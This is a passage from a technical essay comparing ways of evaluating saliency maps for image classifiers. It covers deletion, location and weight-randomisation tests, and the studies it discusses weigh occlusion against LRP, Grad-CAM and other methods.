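| Deletion | How fast the output falls as the tester hides the top-ranked patches | A ranking of patches by how much a grey square there confuses the model |
| Location | How much of the map falls on the object | An outline of the object, drawn without running the model |
| Stability | How little the map changes when the input changes slightly | The same map for every image |
| Weight randomisation | How much the map changes when random numbers replace trained weights | Random noise |

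Only the deletion test compares the map with the model's outputs on changed inputs, so it comes closest to measuring whether the map predicts what the model does. The other three tests are better at detecting particular faults, such as a map that does not depend on the model's weights.

### Judging occlusion by occlusion

The deletion test hides patches and records the output, which is also how occlusion gets its scores. If both use the same patches, replacement and output, the first step of the test repeats a measurement already made for occlusion. The patch that occlusion ranks first is the one whose removal lowers the output most, so no other method can do better at that step.

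The guarantee covers only the first step. In the three-patch example, a ranking that starts with the dogs still does better over the whole run than occlusion's ranking. The circularity therefore helps occlusion most when the test hides only a few patches or the patches hardly interact.

It is a more serious problem if occlusion and the deletion test use the same replacement. Suppose the model responds to a grey square over patch b as it would to a cat's face, and the logit falls by 5. Occlusion gives b a score of 5, although the second dog is redundant. A deletion test that also uses grey hides b first, and the output drops from 8 to 3, which confirms the ranking. If the test used a patch of grass instead, the output would stay at 8.

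LRP never runs the model on a masked image, so its scores cannot reflect such artefacts. A win for LRP in a deletion test is therefore stronger evidence than the same win for occlusion. LRP beat leave-one-out in such a test on long film reviews, though the test hid larger blocks of text than leave-one-out had scored.

To avoid favouring occlusion, the test should use a different replacement and different patches from those that produced the map. For example, a map made with 32-pixel grey squares could be tested by inpainting patches on a shifted grid. Rankings of methods can flip with the replacement, so the test should try more than one alternative. But if the user wants to know how covering part of the picture with grey changes the model's output, occlusion measures that directly, and its advantage is legitimate.

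Some of LRP's early reputation comes from a deletion test that did not include occlusion. Samek and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity maps, which use the size of the gradient, and with deconvolution, an earlier way of running a network backward. They took 5,040 images from each of three datasets and replaced each image's 100 top-ranked squares, each 9 × 9 pixels, with random pixels, which changed 15.7% of the image. Following LRP's rankings lowered the output most on all three datasets, while on one of them the sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. They argued that the test does not favour LRP, because the test never uses conservation. That is right, but the experiment shows only that LRP did better than two other backward methods.

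### Does the map fall on the object?

Location tests compare a map with a box or outline people have drawn around the object. They assume the model relies on the object. If a classifier recognises pomeranians by their leads, a correct map highlights the lead and fails the test, while a map that wrongly highlights the dog passes.

Location and deletion tests can also disagree about ordinary models. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, compared an LRP-based method with attention rollout on ImageNet photographs. They measured location by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object divided by the total area they cover. Rollout scored 0.36 and the LRP-based method 0.20. They also removed patches one at a time in both orders and took the difference between the results, as in SRG. On this test the LRP-based method scored higher, at 0.34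 to rollout's 0.27. Its highlighted pixels fell on the object 91% of the time but covered only 22% of it. A model may need only a dog's face to recognise the dog, and a map that marks just the face scores lower on location because it leaves out the body.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, built a stricter location test. They joined four photographs into a 2 × 2 grid and explained the network's output for the class of one of them. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that photograph's quarter of the grid, so a uniform map gets 0.25. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

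An occlusion map that looks wrong may still be accurate. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the map for one breed also highlighted the other dog. This was correct because the network processes the whole grid, and the second dog's features did affect the first breed's logit.

Rao and colleagues therefore made a second version of the test, called DiFull, in which each photograph has its own classification head and the other three cannot affect its output. Any score outside the correct quarter is certainly wrong. Occlusion did well because hiding a disconnected photograph does not change the output. RISE did badly with 1,000 masks because a pixel in the wrong quarter gets credit whenever it shares a mask with important pixels, and that was too few masks to average this out.

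LRP also did almost perfectly on DiFull, but unlike occlusion, it isn't guaranteed to. Rao and colleagues show that LRP can give high scores to pixels with no influence in an equivalent network with the same outputs. DiFull is also a coarse test that doesn't measure whether the scores within the correct quarter are accurate, so passing it is necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

In the original grid test, where the whole grid can affect the output, a version of LRP did best. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last few layers of a network, which is easier than tracing the output back to the pixels. To compare the methods at the same depth, Rao and colleagues ran each one at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of VGG19 and ResNet-152. At the final layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input located the photograph about as well as Grad-CAM, and much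 of the apparent difference between methods disappeared. LRP did well at all three depths, while occlusion improved towards the final layer.

LRP's result depended heavily on its settings. The winning version used the z⁺-rule, which ignores negative contributions, in most convolutional layers. Rao and colleagues also tried the γ-rule, where a larger γ gives more weight to positive contributions. LRP located the photograph poorly with γ at 0.01 or below, especially at the input, but did well on both networks with higher values.

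Their explanation makes the win less impressive. A rule that favours positive contributions preserves the signs of the scores at the final layer, where most methods already locate the object well. The pixel map mostly repeats the final layer's result and leaves out evidence against the class from earlier layers. The location test counts only positive scores, so it does not penalise this omission.

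### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a trained network should change if the network's learned weights are destroyed. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compared the new maps with the original. If the maps hardly change, they probably show features of the image, such as its edges, rather than what the network learned.

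Several versions of LRP do badly on this test. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) studied LRP and seven other methods that send scores backward by modified rules. They found that the maps from all except DeepLIFT were independent of the weights in the later layers. This finding is serious because a classifier separates one class from another in those layers. Their slides for the paper list LRP's αβ-rule among the methods that fail Adebayo and colleagues' test.

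A small calculation shows how a backward rule can lose this information. Suppose each layer has two neurons and the rule passes on only positive shares. At each layer, the first neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron sends 40% and 60%. After three layers, relevance that started entirely at the first neuron is split about 58 to 42, and relevance that started entirely at the second is split about 56 to 44, so the result barely depends on where the relevance started. Negative shares can prevent this blending, which is why the problem is worst for rules that drop them.

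The same weakness can appear when the user asks about another class. Klotz and colleagues compared the map for one class with the map for another on three sets of satellite and aerial images, using a measure from the paper by Sixt and colleagues. Occlusion averaged 0.76 and LRP 0.25, where a higher score means the maps differ more. Some similarity is reasonable if the two classes depend on the same part of the scene, but this applies to both methods. We therefore learn much less from these LRP maps about why the model chose one class over another.

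Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), most of whom had helped to develop LRP, replied to the criticism from randomisation tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They argued that the test is a poor way to rank methods. They replaced the 30 top-ranked squares in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and recorded how far the output of three convolutional networks fell. Several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, the gradient times the input and integrated gradients, but in the randomisation test those three methods look better than LRP.

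One cause is that the randomisation test favours noisy maps. It usually measures how similar two maps are with an index that depends on how their pixels vary together. Two maps of unrelated noise barely vary together, so they score very well even though they contain no information. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps gradient-based methods pass.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should keep some of its features when weights are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain pavement, no choice of weights above them can make it affect the output, so its score should be zero before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive. If one group of neurons is at least five times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has, by their formula, only about a 6% chance of contributing more once the weights above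 are random. Even the output can survive in networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated.

These arguments show that a bigger change in the explanation is not always better. They do not refute Sixt and colleagues' criticism of some versions of LRP, because a map that is independent of the later layers is a problem even if some similarity is normal. Binder and colleagues accept that randomising the weights should change the explanation, and recommend using the randomisation test only as a pass or fail check. They also concede that their own evidence comes from a deletion test, which has the drawback of altering the images.

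*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes another reading, in which maps of this kind show the information the network used from the input but do not score the inputs. Such a map could help a person see which features the network picked up, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which of two patches matters more.

Occlusion depends on the model's weights by construction, since it uses only the model's outputs. It can still produce a structured map from a network with random weights, because covering a bright object changes the output more than covering a dark corner does.

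### A benchmark that tested its own measures

Klotz and colleagues compared occlusion, LIME, LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM on the satellite and aerial images, using ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 classifiers. A single image can contain several kinds of land, and one kind often fills most of the frame. They scored the maps with ten measures, after testing the measures themselves with a framework called MetaQuantus.

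MetaQuantus adds random noise to the images or to the model's weights. Small disturbances leave the predicted class unchanged, and large ones change it. A reliable measure should meet four conditions:

- After a small disturbance, its scores should have a similar distribution.
- After a small disturbance, it should rank the explanation methods in the same order.
- After a large disturbance, the distribution of its scores should change.
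- After a large disturbance, it should prefer the original explanation to the disturbed one.

The reliability score is the average over the four conditions, and 1 is perfect. The table shows it next to the results for eight of the measures, averaged over the three datasets. Higher is better in every column.

| Measure | Reliability | Occlusion | LRP | Grad-CAM | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
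| Faithfulness estimate | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Cumulative deletion | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Location of the top pixels | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Share of the object found | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Stability, average change | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Stability, largest change | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Difference between classes | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
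| Weight randomisation | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The faithfulness estimate correlates the scores of the top-ranked pixels with the fall in output when those pixels are removed. Occlusion scores highest on this measure, but only ties with LRP when the test removes whole segments cumulatively. Occlusion's lead could be partly circular, because it also computes its scores by removing parts of the input, but the averages are not enough to confirm this.

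The location measures are the least reliable because when an object such as a forest fills the whole frame, every pixel lies on the object and every map gets a perfect score. The deletion measures have a related problem, since hiding one field leaves plenty of identical farmland and the output barely changes. On one dataset, cumulative deletion scored 0.01 out of 1 on a test of whether it rates the original explanation higher after a large disturbance. Its overall reliability on that dataset was 0.61 with black filling and the usual order, and rose to 0.75 when Klotz and colleagues hid the least important segments first and filled them with the average colour.

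A measure can be reliable without being useful. Average stability has one of the highest reliability scores in the table, yet random maps score better on this measure than every real method. The two stability measures also give conflicting results for occlusion and LRP. Klotz and colleagues recommend stability and randomisation measures because they are reliable, but acknowledge that reliability does not show that a measure captures an explanation's quality.

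Overall they favour Grad-CAM, which is fast and did well on most measures. Neither occlusion nor LRP is the general winner in the table, since occlusion distinguishes classes far better but LRP's maps are much less prone to large jumps. The comparison covers only one set-up for each method. Occlusion used a black 50-pixel square, which covers 17% of a 120-pixel image, and LRP used a different rule in each third of the network.

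Conservation also makes pixel scores hard to compare between classes that cover different areas of these images. In a photograph of farmland and buildings, the logits for the two classes were about equal, so LRP distributed a similar total for each. Because the farmland covered a much larger area, its pixel scores reached only 0.02, compared with 0.18 for the buildings. A reader who compares the brightness of single pixels would wrongly conclude that the farmland mattered less to its own class than the buildings did to theirs.

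### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The broadest comparison is *Does Explainability Transfer?*, an August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. It tested 13 explanation methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each. The classifiers were a ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16 and six newer designs that modify attention or combine it with convolution.

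Occlusion, RISE and LIME ran on all eight networks, but AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, so the direct comparison with LRP covers only that network. The available software has no suitable rules for the newer networks' attention, and Captum's standard version of LRP failed on parts of every transformer.

| Method | Location (higher is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation | Time per map |
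|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 11.0 s |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.19 | −0.006 | 0.67 s |
| LIME | 0.87 | 1.68 | −0.014 | 1.49 s |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.009 | 57 ms |

The first three columns of numbers are for ViT-B/16. The times for occlusion, RISE and LIME are averages over all eight networks, so they are only roughly comparable with AttnLRP's.

The location score is the share of photographs in which the map's highest pixel falls inside a box around the object. These boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61, so occlusion's score of 0.76 is modest. Its lead of 0.03 over RISE could be due to chance with 1,000 photographs. LIME and AttnLRP scored higher, but the test uses only one pixel from each map.

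Nishankar and colleagues show how much the boxes inflate some methods' scores. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three networks, but only between 0.51 and 0.60 when they measured the share of the whole map that fell inside the object's exact outline. They consider this stricter measure better, but they did not run it on occlusion, RISE, LIME or AttnLRP, so we don't know whether AttnLRP would still lead occlusion under it.

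RISE was by far the most stable of the four, but its maps were also the most diffuse, and a nearly even map can't change much. Attention rollout was even more stable, at 0.09, but its location score of 0.64 was hardly better than a random point's. LIME's poor stability may be partly due to its random masks, since the paper lists RISE, but not LIME, among the methods that used a fixed random seed.

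The faithfulness correlation, which tests whether the summed scores of randomly hidden pixels predict the change in output, did not separate the methods. Every average lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while correlations for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. A statistical test showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.57) among the 11 methods that ran on all eight networks, a group that excludes AttnLRP.

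The settings probably explain much of this. Each set contained 224 pixels, or 0.4% of the image. On ViT-B/16 that is about one pixel per token, so the test never hides a recognizable part of the picture. The benchmark also uses absolute values, which turn a correct negative score into a wrong prediction that the output will fall. A null result under these conditions does not show that the methods are equally faithful.

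Nishankar and colleagues conclude from these results that slow perturbation methods offer little practical gain. In the chart that supports this claim, "fidelity" is the location score averaged over the networks. A map can highlight the object without showing what the model used, so the chart shows only that slow methods do not locate objects better than fast ones.

In the benchmark, a method can do well on location and poorly on faithfulness, or the reverse. A second faithfulness measure hides pixels in ranked order, 448 at a time, and correlates their scores with the falls in output. Of the 11 methods that ran on every network, the plain gradient had the highest average correlation over the eight networks, 0.14, although it was one of the worst methods for location. RISE came second at 0.11 and occlusion third at 0.08. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image,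 had the best average rank for location but scored −0.04 on this measure. The differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), so they don't prove that the slower methods are worth the extra time, but they don't support the claim that those methods aren't worth it either.

The running times are also less informative than they look, because the paper does not give occlusion's window size and stride or the number of RISE masks. If each forward pass took the same time, occlusion used about 16 times as many passes as RISE. RISE's time of 0.67 seconds also suggests that it used far fewer masks than the thousands in the original method. The order was different in the tests on satellite images, where occlusion took 2.0 seconds, LIME 28.6 and LRP 0.38. Occlusion was about five times slower than LRP in those tests, compared with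 about 190 times slower in the newer benchmark. With a 50-pixel window and a stride of 10, occlusion needs only 65 passes on a 120-pixel image.

Results from one network are also a weak guide to another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by location on each network. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger of two networks with a simplified, linear form of attention was only 0.17. A user choosing between occlusion and LRP would learn more from a small deletion test on their own model, with the signs kept and whole patches hidden, than from published rankings.
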